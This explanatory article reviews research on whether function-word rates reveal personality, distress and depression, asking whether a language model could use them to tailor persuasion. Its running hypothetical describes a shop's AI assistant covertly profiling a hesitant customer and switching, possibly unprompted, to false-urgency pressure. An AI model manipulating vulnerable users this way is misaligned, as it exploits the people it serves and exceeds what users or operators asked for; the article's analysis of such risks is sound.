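# Language models inferring psychological traits from function words to tailor persuasion

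## Function words, psychological traits and tailored messages

Function words are words with a mainly grammatical role: pronouns ("I", "she"), articles ("the", "a"), prepositions ("of", "with"), conjunctions ("and", "but"), auxiliary verbs ("should", "have") and negations ("not", "never"). Content words (nouns, main verbs, adjectives and most adverbs) convey what a text is about. Psychologists have counted function words in diaries, essays, emails and recorded speech for decades, and they report that how often people use them varies with personality, mood and social standing.

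A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, processes the function words in every message a person types. It might use them to estimate the person's psychological traits and then send a tailored message, one whose wording or argument fits a trait of its recipient. If the person doesn't know about the inference, it is covert profiling, even if no one stores the result.

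Suppose a customer asks an online shop's assistant, which is a language model, about a winter coat in hesitant messages full of "I" and "my". The assistant treats the wording as a sign of distress and switches from neutral product descriptions to writing that only two coats remain and the price goes up at midnight. It might do this whether or not anyone set it up to. Whether anything like this happens is a separate question from whether it would sell more coats.

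### A few hundred words, half of all English

*The Psychological Functions of Function Words* (Chung and Pennebaker, 2007) reports that an average native English speaker knows well over 100,000 words. Fewer than 400 of them are function words, but these make up more than half of daily speech. *The Psychological Meaning of Words* (Tausczik and Pennebaker, 2010) gives figures of about 500 words and 55%. Counts differ because the boundary between function words and other words is slightly unclear. In Chung and Pennebaker's archive of 67 million words, the twenty most common words are all function words and account for about 30% of the text.

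Grammar explains this imbalance. Changing the subject from coats to cancer brings in new nouns and verbs, but sentences on either subject need articles, prepositions and pronouns. English has only a small set of these words and rarely adds to it, though it gains new nouns every year.

People also choose function words with little attention. A customer may hesitate between "coat" and "jacket" but is unlikely to hesitate over the "a" before it. Chung and Pennebaker go further, writing that in conversation people have "virtually no control or memory" over how they use these words. Their evidence on that page is a demonstration, not an experiment. They ask the reader to guess how often articles have just appeared. Articles make up 6.6% of the chapter's words, compared with 4.0% in normal speech. Reading research offers some laboratory support. *Spanish Readers Skip Articles Regardless of Gender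 and Number Agreement* describes experiments by Staub and colleagues, which found that readers often miss an omitted or repeated "of" or "to". But overlooking a word on a page is different from choosing one, and someone who rereads a message before sending it can change any word in it.

Psychologists were drawn to function words because people pay little attention to them. A person who wants to seem calm can leave out "afraid" but probably won't think to limit their use of "I". Function words also carry meaning. A speaker who says "he gave her the ring" rather than "a ring" assumes that the listener knows which ring.

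### How LIWC counts

The standard tool is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that calculates the percentage of a text's words that fall into each of its categories. James Pennebaker, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, began developing it with Martha Francis in the early 1990s. He had been asking people to write about upheavals in their lives and wanted to know which features of the essays were associated with better health afterwards. Human judges worked slowly, disagreed with one another and, according to Tausczik and Pennebaker, tended to become depressed when they read distressing stories.

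LIWC goes through a text word by word and looks each word up in its dictionaries, which are simply lists. Some lists need no judgement: the article list holds "a", "an" and "the". For the more subjective ones, such as emotion words, panels of three judges voted on each candidate, and two votes settled it. Take this sentence:

"I think I should have told my sister, but I was afraid of it."

It has 14 words. "I" occurs three times and "my" once, so the first-person singular rate (the share of words that are "I", "me", "my" and the like) is 4 out of 14, or 29%. Those four words plus "should", "have", "but", "was", "of" and "it" make 10 function words out of 14, or 71%. The other four words, "think", "told", "sister" and "afraid", convey nearly all of the content. LIWC can count one word in several categories. For example, it counts "it" as a function word, a pronoun and an impersonal pronoun.

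The method is crude, as its makers admit. LIWC ignores context, so it counts "mad about him" as anger. It also counts "was" as an auxiliary verb even when it is the only verb, as in "I was afraid". Such errors matter more in short texts than in long ones, so short chats are difficult to profile. LIWC's *How It Works* advises some scepticism about any text under 25 to 50 words. In the sentence about the sister, "I", "my" and "me" together make up 29% of the words, which looks extraordinary against an average of about 5% in Chung and Pennebaker's archive. But dropping the third "I" lowers the rate to 23% without changing the meaning. A customer's single question about a coat supports no conclusion of this kind, though twenty long messages might.

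### Traits, states and the usual yardstick

Researchers test whether a word rate reveals personality by comparing it with a measure of personality. Most use the Big Five, the standard set of traits: openness (curiosity and taste for new ideas), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth and cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to worry, sadness and anger). Some researchers measure negative emotionality, a general tendency to feel distress that is close to neuroticism.

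The trait scores nearly always come from self-report questionnaires. People rate how well statements such as "I worry a lot" describe them, and the researcher averages the ratings for each trait. This is cheap and fast, and Chung and Pennebaker complain that these advantages have led psychologists to overlook the weaknesses: people answer in biased ways, and their self-descriptions often reflect their theories of themselves. A program that "predicts neuroticism" is therefore predicting how somebody fills in a neuroticism questionnaire, and some of its errors may come from flaws in the questionnaire.

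Word rates respond to temporary states, such as a bad afternoon or a month of grief, as well as to traits, which are lasting tendencies. One person's rates can change a lot. Chung and Pennebaker report that Rudolph Giuliani's rate of first-person singular pronouns in press conferences rose from about 2% to over 7% around the spring of 2000. He was then mayor of New York, and in that period his marriage broke up, doctors diagnosed his cancer and he left a Senate race. The rate can also fall after bad news. Among more than 1,000 bloggers, it fell from 7.1% to 5.9% in the hours after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and had only partly recovered a week later.

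The rate also depends on the listener and the occasion. On the Watergate tapes, President Nixon's rate was 3.0% with his aide John Ehrlichman and 5.1% with H. R. Haldeman, whom a colleague described as Nixon's true partner in running the White House. Across the archive, "I" by itself makes up about 1% of the words in published writing and nearly 6% in essays about emotional events. A high rate in a customer's messages could therefore come from a worrying disposition, a bad week, or merely the fact that people asking for help talk about themselves. The bad week might well be more useful for the shop to know about, but an assistant that records it as a disposition will be wrong about the customer months later.

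### What a correlation says about one person

Studies report the link between a word rate and a trait as a correlation, r, which ranges from -1 to 1. At 1 the two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line, at -1 one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises, and at 0 they have no straight-line relation. Squaring r gives the share of the variance between people in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. This share is 25% for r = .50, an example given in *Meaningful Associations Redux*, and 9% for r = .30.

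Such a figure is easy to overinterpret. *Psychology’s Misuse of Statistics and Persistent Dismissal of its Critics* retells a classroom exchange of the psychologist James Lamiell, who had told his students that even the best personality measures correlated only about .30 with the behaviour they should predict. Squaring that correlation gives 9%, the share of the variation in behaviour across a group that the measure accounts for. As the exchange showed, this does not mean that 9% of people behave consistently, or that people behave consistently 9% of the time. Nor does it directly describe any one member of the group.

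A more concrete way to put it is to ask how often the signal would place a person on the correct side of the median. Suppose the assistant guesses that every customer with an above-median word rate is also above the median in distress, and that everyone else is below it. If both quantities follow the normal bell curve jointly, the chance that a guess is right is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. To see where this comes from, picture each customer as a point on a chart, with word rate running across, distress running up, and the two medians cutting the chart into quarters. The guess is right in the upper-right quarter, where both are high, and in the lower-left, where both are low. At r = 0 each quarter holds a fourth of the customers. As r rises, the cloud of points stretches along the diagonal and those two quarters fill up. Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*,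 derives the share in one of them, 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π), and notes that the mathematician Stieltjes already knew the result in 1889. The opposite quarter has the same share by symmetry, as SAS's *Compute multivariate normal orthant probabilities* explains, so the two together give the formula.

| Correlation r | Variance in common (r squared) | Chance of the correct side | Correct guesses per 1,000 people |
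|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 500 |
| .10 | 1% | 53% | 532 |
| .30 | 9% | 60% | 597 |
| .50 | 25% | 67% | 667 |
| .80 | 64% | 80% | 795 |

Correlations in this field are rarely as large as those in the lower rows of the table. *Proposing Necessary but Not Sufficient Conditions Analysis* cites a survey of 708 correlations from research on individual differences, in which the median was .19, a quarter were below .11, and fewer than 3% exceeded .50. Correlations between single function-word categories and traits are mostly near the .10 row.

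The table averages over everyone, and people with extreme signals are easier to classify. At r = .30, a customer whose word rate is two standard deviations above the mean (roughly one customer in 44) has a 74% chance of being above the median in distress. At r = .10, the chance is 58%. Tausczik and Pennebaker point out that word use rarely follows a normal curve, so all these percentages are approximations.

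A weak signal can still be worth money. In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, Funder and Ozer (2019) argue that squaring r is misleading, and that even an r of .05, which explains very little about a single event, may have consequences in the "not-very-long run". At .05 the assistant would place about 516 customers in 1,000 correctly, which is useless for judging any one of them. Over a million customers, though, it would make some 16,000 more correct guesses than it would by guessing at random. The shop may be satisfied with that, though the customers who get the wrong treatment have less reason to be.

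### Inference without a word list

Developers train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text, without giving it a list of pronouns or a step that calculates their percentage. Much of that text, including forum posts, letters, diaries and novels, reveals something about the person writing or speaking. What a person says next depends partly on who they are, so a model predicts better if its internal calculations track features of the writer. The model turns each word or piece of a word in a new message, including every "I" and "but", into a string of numbers, then combines these strings over many layers. The result can reflect mood, education or temperament, even though no part of the program bears that label. Someone can then ask the model to rate how neurotic the writer seems on a scale from 1 to 5 without having trained it on labelled examples of that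 task, which researchers call zero-shot inference. The rating may rest on function words, but it may equally rest on a word such as "afraid", a topic such as sisters, spelling or a stereotype, and the score alone doesn't show which. The model might also write differently to different customers without ever stating a score.

### The four steps from wording to persuasion

The shopping assistant can do what the story describes only if four things are true, and each needs its own evidence.

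1. Signal. Distressed people, as a group, must use function words differently from calm ones. A study of thousands of people can establish this even where the difference is tiny.
2. Inference. The model must get from one customer's messages to a usable judgement about that customer. If all it has is a signal of r = .30 and it treats everyone above the median as distressed, four in ten of the people it picks out are calmer than the typical customer. A model that draws on content words as well may do better, but then the function words may have had little to do with it.
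3. Adaptation. The model must change its replies because of that judgement. It may do so because the shop's instructions call for it. The more troubling case is unprompted adaptation, where the replies follow the user's traits though neither the user nor the operator asked for it.
4. Persuasive effect. The urgent appeal must sell more coats to distressed customers than the message they would otherwise have received. If "only two left" works just as well on everybody, the shop could send it to everybody, and the profiling has added nothing.

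## What function words show about personality

In 1999 the psychologists James Pennebaker and Laura King tested the first of the four steps, whether people with different traits use function words differently. For this to be true, a person's word rates had to be fairly stable, because a rate that changes at random from day to day can't reflect a lasting trait. The rates also had to correlate with scores on a personality questionnaire.

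One study tested whether people's language use is stable by comparing several texts from each writer: daily diaries by 15 inpatients in treatment for substance abuse, daily class assignments by 35 students, and journal abstracts by 40 social psychologists. More than 36 language categories showed good internal consistency, meaning that writers who ranked high on a category in some of their texts tended to rank high in the others.

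That result is weaker than it sounds, because internal consistency describes a whole set of texts and rises with the number of texts. If any two texts by the same person correlate at r, then k texts together have a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = .15, one text has a reliability of .15 and twenty texts have .78. *How Taking a Word for a Word Can Be Problematic* (Mehl, Robbins and Holleran, 2012) reports correlations of .08 to .18 between two language samples from the same person and notes that Pennebaker and King's figures for single texts were similar. So messages from twenty different days are a much better guide to a customer's habitual style than one long message, which reveals little about it.

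Pennebaker and King studied the link between language and traits using stream-of-consciousness essays, in which students write down their thoughts, feelings and sensations as they occur. When Mehl and colleagues reused the task, they told students to write continuously for twenty minutes and ignore grammar and spelling. *Too good to be true?* (2020) reports that the original sample was 1,203 psychology students. Among content words, neuroticism correlated .16 with negative emotion words, and extraversion correlated .15 with positive emotion words and .12 with social references. For function words, *Self-adaptive Privacy Concern Detection for User-generated Content* (2018) summarises the pattern as neurotic people using more first-person singular pronouns and open people fewer, agreeable people using fewer articles, and conscientious people avoiding negations.

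### The pooled correlations

Koutsoumpis and colleagues (2022), in *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment*, pooled the research done since then. Their meta-analysis, a weighted average of results from many studies, covers 31 samples, 85,724 people and 52 LIWC categories in English. About 84,000 of these people rated their own personality, and observers rated the personality of 1,637 people.

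The team reports each correlation as a plain r and as ρ, which estimates what the correlation would be if the personality questionnaire measured its trait without random error. The correction is small, raising the correlation between "I" and neuroticism from .09 to .10. The table shows ρ for the strongest function-word category for each trait, with figures from the supplement to *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment*. The supplement reports emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, so the table's last row reverses the signs.

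| Trait | Strongest function-word category | ρ, self-ratings | ρ, observers' ratings | Strongest of all 52 categories, self-ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Articles | .09 | .04 | Words over six letters, .11 |
| Conscientiousness | Negations | −.06 | −.08 | Negative emotion words, −.12 |
| Extraversion | "We" | .06 | −.01 | Social words, .08 |
| Agreeableness | "We" | .07 | .00 | Anger words, −.14 |
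| Neuroticism | "I" | .10 | .29 | Negative emotion words, .12 |

Most of the 1999 pattern still holds, but the effects are small. Neurotic people use "I" more, open people use it less (−.07), and conscientious people use fewer negations. The link between agreeableness and articles has shrunk to −.03, with a margin of error that reaches zero. No function-word category ranks first among the 52 in any row.

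A correlation of .10 across some 84,000 people is hard to explain by chance. But guessing from how often people use "I", the best function-word signal in the table, would put only about 532 people in 1,000 on the correct side of the median for neuroticism.

### Nine categories against thirty-seven

A sensible profiler would use many categories at once, so Koutsoumpis and colleagues also calculated how much of the variance in each trait the categories account for together. They did this for all categories, for function words alone and for content words alone. The function-word and content-word columns don't add up exactly to the column for all categories, because a few categories, such as word count, belong to neither group and the two groups overlap in what they predict.

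| Trait (self-rated) | Function words alone | Content words alone | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.5% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.9% | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| Extraversion | 1.0% | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| Agreeableness | 1.5% | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| Neuroticism | 1.7% | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Average | 1.3% | 3.7% | 5.1% |

Function words are frequent, but they explain only about a third as much of the variance in personality as content words do. The gap is smallest for neuroticism. It is partly due to how LIWC sorts words, with 37 content categories here and only nine for function words. On average, a function-word category explains slightly more variance than a content category. But a profiler needs the total, which is 1.3% for function words. That corresponds to a combined correlation of about .11, enough to place 54% of people on the correct side of the median. All the categories together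 place about 57% correctly.

### What observers make of the same words

The categories are more strongly related to personality ratings when somebody else rates the writer or speaker. They account for 38.5% of the variance in observers' ratings, while function words alone account for about 5% and content words alone for about 29%. Swearing correlates −.39 with observer-rated agreeableness and −.10 with self-rated agreeableness.

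The way observers form judgements explains this better than the idea that they see people more clearly than people see themselves. An observer who hears somebody swear may rate that person as disagreeable, which produces a correlation whether or not people who swear are disagreeable. Psychologists distinguish cue utilisation, how observers use a cue in their judgements, from cue validity, how well the cue indicates the trait. In the two studies that allowed a comparison, observers' ratings agreed only weakly with self-ratings, with average correlations from .05 for agreeableness to .16 for extraversion.

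Among function words, "I" shows the gap between observer ratings and self-ratings most clearly. Its use correlates with observer-rated neuroticism at .29, almost three times its correlation with self-rated neuroticism, although the margin of error is wide (.10 to .49). Koutsoumpis and colleagues found that 20 of 260 possible pairs of trait and word category correlate in both kinds of rating, the "kernel of truth" in their title. Among the clearer pairs, the only ones involving function words link neuroticism with "I", pronouns in general, negations and articles. A language model that reads a stranger's messages is in the observer's position, so it could agree closely with human judges and still be wrong about the writer.

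### Why "I" or "the" might follow a trait

Most explanations start from the idea that anxious or unhappy people say "I" more because their attention is on their own state. *Notes from the Underground* tested a version of this and found that rumination, going over the same worries again and again, partially mediated the link between "I" and neuroticism. Neurotic people ruminate more, and people who ruminate say "I" more, which accounts for part of the correlation. This statistical result doesn't establish whether rumination causes the wording, and the paper calls rumination a "candidate mechanism".

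*World Trade Center responders in their own words* (2020), which used language to predict symptoms of post-traumatic stress, lists the proposed meanings of the first-person singular ("I") as depressed, low status, personal, emotional and informal.

Articles and prepositions have a different explanation. Articles come before nouns and prepositions tie nouns together, so both pile up in writing about things and categories, which is often formal or analytic. Compare two complaints about a coat:

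"The fit of the coat on the shoulders is the problem."

"I think it's too tight on me."

The first has four articles, two prepositions and no pronouns. The second has no articles, one preposition and three pronouns. If open people enjoy ideas and write more like the first customer, they should use more articles, fewer pronouns and longer words, and the meta-analysis finds all three. Prepositions should also rise with openness, but their pooled correlation with it is .02, indistinguishable from zero. Their correlation with conscientiousness is slightly higher, at .05.

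This account rests mainly on which words occur together. Chung and Pennebaker acknowledge that the links between function words and social processes are correlational, and that changing goals and contexts might drive word use, though they think this unlikely given the range of texts they studied. One small study from Pennebaker's laboratory did follow a physical change, in two adults undergoing testosterone therapy who provided one to two years of journals or emails and the dates of their injections. As the hormone wore off, both referred more to other people. The result is interesting, but two participants are too few to support a general conclusion.

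### Pronouns and rank

The attention account has its best support in research on status. *Pronoun Use Reflects Standings in Social Hierarchies* (Graesser, Pennebaker and colleagues, 2014) describes five studies of people in small groups, in which higher-ranking members' pronouns tended to refer to others and lower-ranking members' pronouns to themselves. The American Scholar's *The Powerless I*, which credits Ewa Kacewicz and Pennebaker with leading the work, reports that people of high status used "I", "my" and "me" less and "we", "us" and "you" more, both in person and in writing. In some of the studies the ranks already existed, as in emails between a student and a professor, while in others the researchers manipulated status.

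Assigning ranks in an experiment helps to separate the effect of the situation from that of the person. If somebody's pronouns change when an experimenter gives them a higher or lower position, the position has caused the change. This supports the idea that use of "I" reflects where a speaker's attention is, and adds to the evidence that it depends on the listener. The shop's customer, asking for help from a chatbot with information about the stock, might write like a junior colleague during the chat and like a boss for the rest of the day.

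### The narcissism link that disappeared

Many people, including psychologists, have assumed that people who often say "I" are conceited. *Narcissism and the use of personal pronouns* (1988) seemed to confirm this. The researchers asked 24 men and 24 women to talk for about five minutes on any subject, gave them the Narcissistic Personality Inventory and counted their pronouns. People with higher narcissism scores tended to use more first-person singular pronouns.

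Forty-eight people is a small sample for this purpose. Even if narcissism had no connection with "I", the correlation in a sample of that size would fall between about −.28 and .28 95% of the time. *Narcissism and the use of personal pronouns revisited*, by Carey, Brucks and colleagues, retested the link with 4,811 people, five laboratories and five measures of narcissism, in English and German. The overall correlation was .01, which they first printed as .02 and corrected in 2015. An assistant that sorted customers into more and less narcissistic by their use of "I" would be right about 503 times in 1,000.

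Most of the participants were college students, according to Science News' *Saying ‘I’ and ‘me’ all the time doesn’t make you a narcissist*, so the result might not apply to everyone. Still, their tasks included speech and writing, and the sample was a hundred times the size of the original. *The Story of 'I' Tracking* (Berry-Blunt, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) reviews the research as a whole and describes the same sequence, in which small early studies found a link and large later ones found a correlation near zero. A positive correlation between "I" and depression remains.

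The narcissism claim shows that a plausible reading of function words can be wrong. Many people have made the claim in writing, so a language model could easily learn it from its training text.

### The same words on different occasions

Most studies collect one kind of text from each person, so they can't show whether a link between function words and personality would hold in other kinds. Mehl and colleagues collected both speech and writing from 90 students. For two days, each student wore a recorder that saved 30 seconds of sound about five times an hour, and assistants transcribed everything the student said in these clips. Each student later wrote a stream-of-consciousness essay alone in a cubicle.

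The researchers combined five LIWC categories into a score for "verbal immediacy", a personal, here-and-now way of talking. Its marks are many first-person singular pronouns, present-tense verbs and words like "would" and "should", together with few articles and few long words. The score is therefore partly about function words. Its correlations with the two traits changed places:

| Verbal immediacy in | Extraversion | Neuroticism |
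|---|---|---|
| Recorded conversation | .24 | .00 |
| Private essay | −.06 | .24 |

Students who talked this way around other people tended to be outgoing, while those who wrote this way alone at a keyboard tended to be worriers. Students' scores in the two settings were almost uncorrelated (r = .08). With only ninety people, these estimates are imprecise, and the plausible values around .24 run from about .03 to .43. But Mehl and colleagues had predicted the reversal, and the differences between the settings were statistically significant. Some links held in both settings, and the two they mention involve content words: swearing went with low agreeableness, and anger words with low conscientiousness.

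They leave open whether emails, blogs and instant messages count as public or private. The same is unclear for a chat with a shop's AI assistant, because the customer is alone at a keyboard but is talking to something that answers. Frequent use of "I" and "should" might therefore come from a sociable person or an anxious one.

The meta-analysis found a similar pattern with more people but less control. "We" correlates with conscientiousness at .03 in writing and .15 in speech, and with agreeableness at .11 in more formal texts and .03 in informal ones. Prepositions correlate with conscientiousness at .06 when people write or speak without an immediate reply, but the link disappears in live exchanges (−.02). Only three or four of the samples involved speech or live exchange, so those figures are rough.

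Differences in genre can also look like differences in personality. In Chung and Pennebaker's archive, "the" makes up 4.9% of published writing and 2.8% of speech, and "of" makes up 3.0% and 1.5%. Koutsoumpis and colleagues ran their own 15,528-word manuscript through LIWC as a joke. Its many articles pointed to openness, emotional stability and introversion, and its many prepositions to conscientiousness, but both reflected the fact that the text was a scientific paper.

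### Length, and who is writing

Correlations were mostly stronger in longer texts and with older versions of LIWC. One sample averaged about 43 words per person, and another averaged more than 115,000.

Much of the effect of text length is due to chance. If a customer's true rate of first-person singular pronouns is 5% and each word is an independent draw, the measured rate will typically be off by about 2.2 percentage points in a 100-word message and about 0.7 in a 1,000-word text. If customers' true rates differ by a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an assumption for this example), a true correlation of .10 with neuroticism would appear as .06 in 100-word messages and .09 in 1,000-word texts. Real words cluster by topic, which makes short texts even noisier. More text reduces this noise, but it can't raise the correlation above its true value.

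Pronoun use also differs by gender. *Too good to be true?* cites a difference of 0.36 standard deviations, with women using more pronouns. In a group with equal numbers of men and women, that corresponds to a correlation of about .18, which is larger than any link between pronouns and a self-rated trait in the meta-analysis. Where men and women also differ on the trait, a program that seems to infer the trait from pronouns may be detecting gender instead. Even the direction of the difference depends on the task. Mehl and colleagues cite one study in which women used "I" less than men when describing neutral pictures, while Pennebaker and King found that women used it more in personal essays.

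In the meta-analysis, correlations also varied with the gender and age make-up of the sample. The correlation between negations and conscientiousness was about .06 more negative for every ten percentage points more women. The correlation between "we" and extraversion rose by about .04 for every ten years of average age. That trend predicts a difference of .08 between samples with average ages of 20 and 40, which is larger than the average correlation of .06. These comparisons are between whole studies, which differ in many other ways, so they don't show that what a given person's words indicate about them changes with age.

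A harder limit is that the 52 categories are English ones. A Spanish speaker can write "tengo frío" ("I am cold") without a word for "I", because the verb ending shows the subject, and Russian has no articles. People writing in a second language are especially likely to be misread because, as Chung and Pennebaker note, function words are the hardest words for a learner to master. A program that relies on the English averages would give a customer who leaves out "the" a lower score on openness, even if the customer leaves it out because they grew up speaking Russian.

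### Does style reveal more than subject matter?

Chung and Pennebaker write that function words "can provide powerful insight into the human psyche". Pennebaker still holds a version of this view. In *Pennebaker CV 2026*, he calls articles, pronouns and prepositions "powerful markers" of people's linguistic styles, which he says are often linked to other aspects of their lives. This claim is more careful and easier to defend. But if the stronger claim means that function words are more informative about the Big Five than content words are, the pooled results contradict it for every trait, by 1.3% to 3.7% on average.

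One argument for using function words is that people don't think to disguise them. That may be true, but most of the pooled studies used volunteers who had little reason to hide anything, so they don't show how function words and content words compare when someone is trying to seem calm.

Combining many small cues helps less when they overlap, and function-word rates overlap heavily. If k cues each correlate at r with a trait and are unrelated to one another, together they account for k × r² of its variance. Nine unrelated cues at .10 would therefore account for 9%, a useful combined correlation of .30. But "I" is itself a pronoun, and texts with many pronouns tend to have few articles, so pronoun and article rates mostly repeat the information in the rate of "I". For neuroticism, "I" alone accounts for about 1.0% of the variance and all nine function-word categories for 1.7%. Per 1,000 people,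 "I" alone gives 532 correct guesses, and the other eight categories add about nine.

Nine totals also leave out much of how somebody uses several hundred words. LIWC counts a customer's three articles but doesn't record which ones they were, where they appeared or what words followed them. Researchers already combine richer measures, and *Can personality traits be measured by analyzing written language?* (Moreno, Martínez Huertas and colleagues, 2021) pooled 23 independent estimates for computational methods. A language model receives every word in order, so it can respond to the difference between "I think I should" and "should I, I think", which LIWC treats as identical. The 1.3% is therefore not an upper limit on what a model could get from function words, if it relies on them at all.

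## What function words show about depression, distress and vulnerability

Unlike neuroticism, a trait everyone has to some degree, depression is an illness. By the early 1980s, clinicians were reporting that depressed patients say "I" unusually often. If they are right, a program that counts pronouns might find the customers a shop would call vulnerable. "Vulnerable" can mean that a customer has a disorder such as depression, is going through a temporary crisis such as a divorce, or is easier to persuade than other people. None of these implies the others, so a depressed customer may still distrust every sales pitch. Nearly all the research is about disorders.

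### From hand counts to pooled correlations

Walter Weintraub, a physician, counted words by hand in medical interviews and political speeches, and by 1981 he had linked frequent use of "I" to depression. The usual explanation, as with neuroticism, is that unhappy people focus on themselves.

In the best-known test, Stephanie Rude, Eva-Maria Gortner and James Pennebaker (2004) collected essays about coming to college from students who were currently depressed, had once been depressed or had never been depressed. The currently depressed students used more first-person singular pronouns and more negative emotion words than those who had never been depressed. *Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Usage Revisited* (Edwards, 2016) reports that later studies had mixed results. It pooled 13 of them and found an average correlation of .133 between depression and first-person singular pronoun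 use.

Edwards and Holtzman (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use*, extended this to 21 correlations from 3,758 people. They found r = .13, with a margin of error from .10 to .16. They also searched for unpublished results, which matters because journals tend to prefer positive findings. Published and unpublished correlations were about the same size, so the link doesn't seem to be a product of selective publication.

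In the largest test, *Depression, Negative Emotionality, and Self-Referential Language* (2019), Tackman, Sbarra and colleagues combined data from 4,754 people in six laboratories in two countries, following an analysis plan they had put on record in advance. The correlation between depression and self-referential language was .10 (.07 to .13), with little difference between men and women.

*Linguistic features in depression*, a smaller synthesis of 26 papers by Tølbøll, gives higher figures. It found a correlation of .19 between use of "I" and the severity of depression, and depressed people used "I" at an average rate 0.44 standard deviations above that of healthy people. If both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen depressed person would use "I" more than a randomly chosen healthy person about 62% of the time. This comparison makes "I" look like a better indicator of depression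 than it is, because it leaves out people who are unhappy but not ill.

### Depression or general distress?

People with high depression scores usually also have high negative emotionality, a broader tendency to feel distress. Use of "I" might therefore correlate with depression only because it correlates with negative emotionality.

Tackman and colleagues tested whether using "I" more often is a sign of depression specifically by controlling for negative emotionality, in effect comparing people who are equally prone to distress but differ in how depressed they are. The link between "I" and depression became much weaker. When they instead controlled for depression, the link between "I" and negative emotionality held up. They conclude that "I" is better understood as a marker of general proneness to distress than of depression in particular.

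The arithmetic shows why it was necessary to run the test in both directions. If depression (D), negative emotionality (N) and the rate of "I" (I) correlate in pairs, the correlation between depression and "I" after controlling for negative emotionality is

(r_DI − r_NI × r_DN) / √((1 − r_NI²)(1 − r_DN²))

Use of "I" correlates .10 with depression. Suppose it also correlates .13 with negative emotionality, and that depression and negative emotionality correlate .70 with each other. Controlling for negative emotionality would then cut the correlation with depression from .10 to about .01, while controlling for depression would cut the correlation with negative emotionality only from .13 to .08. If both correlations were .10, each would drop to .04, and neither trait would look like the real source. The test can still mislead if one questionnaire is more accurate than the other, because the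 noisier measure's correlation tends to shrink more.

Most of this research also relies on questionnaires, which may capture general unhappiness rather than clinical depression. Stade, Ungar and colleagues (2023), in *Depression and Anxiety Have Distinct and Overlapping Language Patterns*, used trained clinical interviewers instead. They recruited 486 people in Philadelphia, of whom 228 were in a major depressive episode, 273 had generalised anxiety disorder, and 167 had both. Participants answered open questions about recent problems, speaking about 900 words on average, and received separate severity ratings for depression and anxiety.

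"I" correlated .23 with what the depression and anxiety ratings had in common. This is higher than in the pooled studies, perhaps because the sample included many severely ill people and the questions were about personal troubles. "I" was still associated with the severity of depression when Stade and colleagues controlled for anxiety, but it was not associated with anxiety when they controlled for depression. So "I" may be a little more specific to depression than Tackman and colleagues suggest. But anxiety is narrower than negative emotionality, so controlling for it is a weaker test. And when Stade and colleagues used yes-or-no diagnoses instead of severity ratings, the link between "I" and depression was no longer significant after they controlled for anxiety.

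In their results, anxious people said "no" and "not" less, the opposite of what a literal reading of those words might suggest. In an interview that asks about one difficulty after another, "no" often means there is no problem to report.

### Sad stories, happy stories and questions about coats

Tackman and colleagues found a link between depression and the use of "I" when people wrote about personal matters, their identity or what they were thinking at the time. They found no link in impersonal writing or for possessives such as "my", which also count towards the first-person singular rate. A customer who asks "Where is my order?" and "Can I change my size?" will therefore have a high rate for reasons unrelated to mood.

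Even in personal writing, the link between depressive symptoms and the use of "I" depends on the topic. Tuck, Zhu and Thompson (2026), in *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive*, randomly assigned 457 students to write for three minutes about either their saddest or their happiest experience, with matching music. Students with more depressive symptoms used "I" more in the sad stories (r = .15) but not in the happy ones (r = −.05), and the difference was statistically significant. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms*, also found that students with depressive symptoms used more first-person singular pronouns than other students when recalling negative memories.

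The topic of a story affected pronoun use much more than depression did. First-person singular pronouns made up 10.5% of the words in the sad stories and 8.3% in the happy ones, a gap of more than two percentage points. Among the students writing sad stories, those whose depressive symptoms were one standard deviation higher used only about 0.6 percentage points more of these pronouns. A program that doesn't account for the topic will mostly detect the topic rather than depression.

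Research on chat is scarcer. *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service* reports that users of *krisenchat*, a text-message counselling service for children and adolescents, were more likely to have psychiatric symptoms if they used more first-person singular pronouns. This shows that the link can hold in chat messages. But young people contact the service because something is troubling them, so their chats resemble the sad stories. A shopper's question about whether a coat comes in grey is closer to impersonal writing, where Tackman and colleagues found no such link.

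### Where the pattern fails

Edwards and Holtzman found no difference by gender and concluded that the marker "appears to be useful across demographic lines". Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, tested whether it differed by race, using the Facebook posts of 868 Black and White Americans matched on age and gender. White participants with more severe depression used "I" more, but Black participants' use of "I" didn't vary with depression.

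Black participants also used "I" more overall. If that holds elsewhere, a shop that flagged everyone above a single cut-off for "I" use would flag Black customers more often, and the flags would not help identify which of them were depressed.

Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in the language of Black people, or may show in features they didn't examine, such as tone of voice. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replies that the setting might explain the result, because Facebook posts are highly public and people who face prejudice may keep signs of mental illness for more private settings. If so, a private chat with an assistant could reveal more than a Facebook page does, but De Freitas argues for this explanation without new measurements.

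In a Romanian study, *Linguistic markers for major depressive disorder*, Trifu, Nemeș and colleagues recorded 62 patients with depression and 43 healthy people talking for about five minutes about something they enjoyed. The patients used "we" less than the healthy group (a median of 0.14% of words, against 0.54%) and "I" about equally often (5.15% and 5.59%). These figures contradict the paper's abstract, which reverses the usual finding by stating that the patients mostly used the plural "we", not the singular "I". The patients' lower use of "we" is consistent with other research. Rai and colleagues found more "we" among less depressed people, and *Head versus heart*, an analysis of 3.4 million Facebook posts, reports more of it among people who are less lonely.

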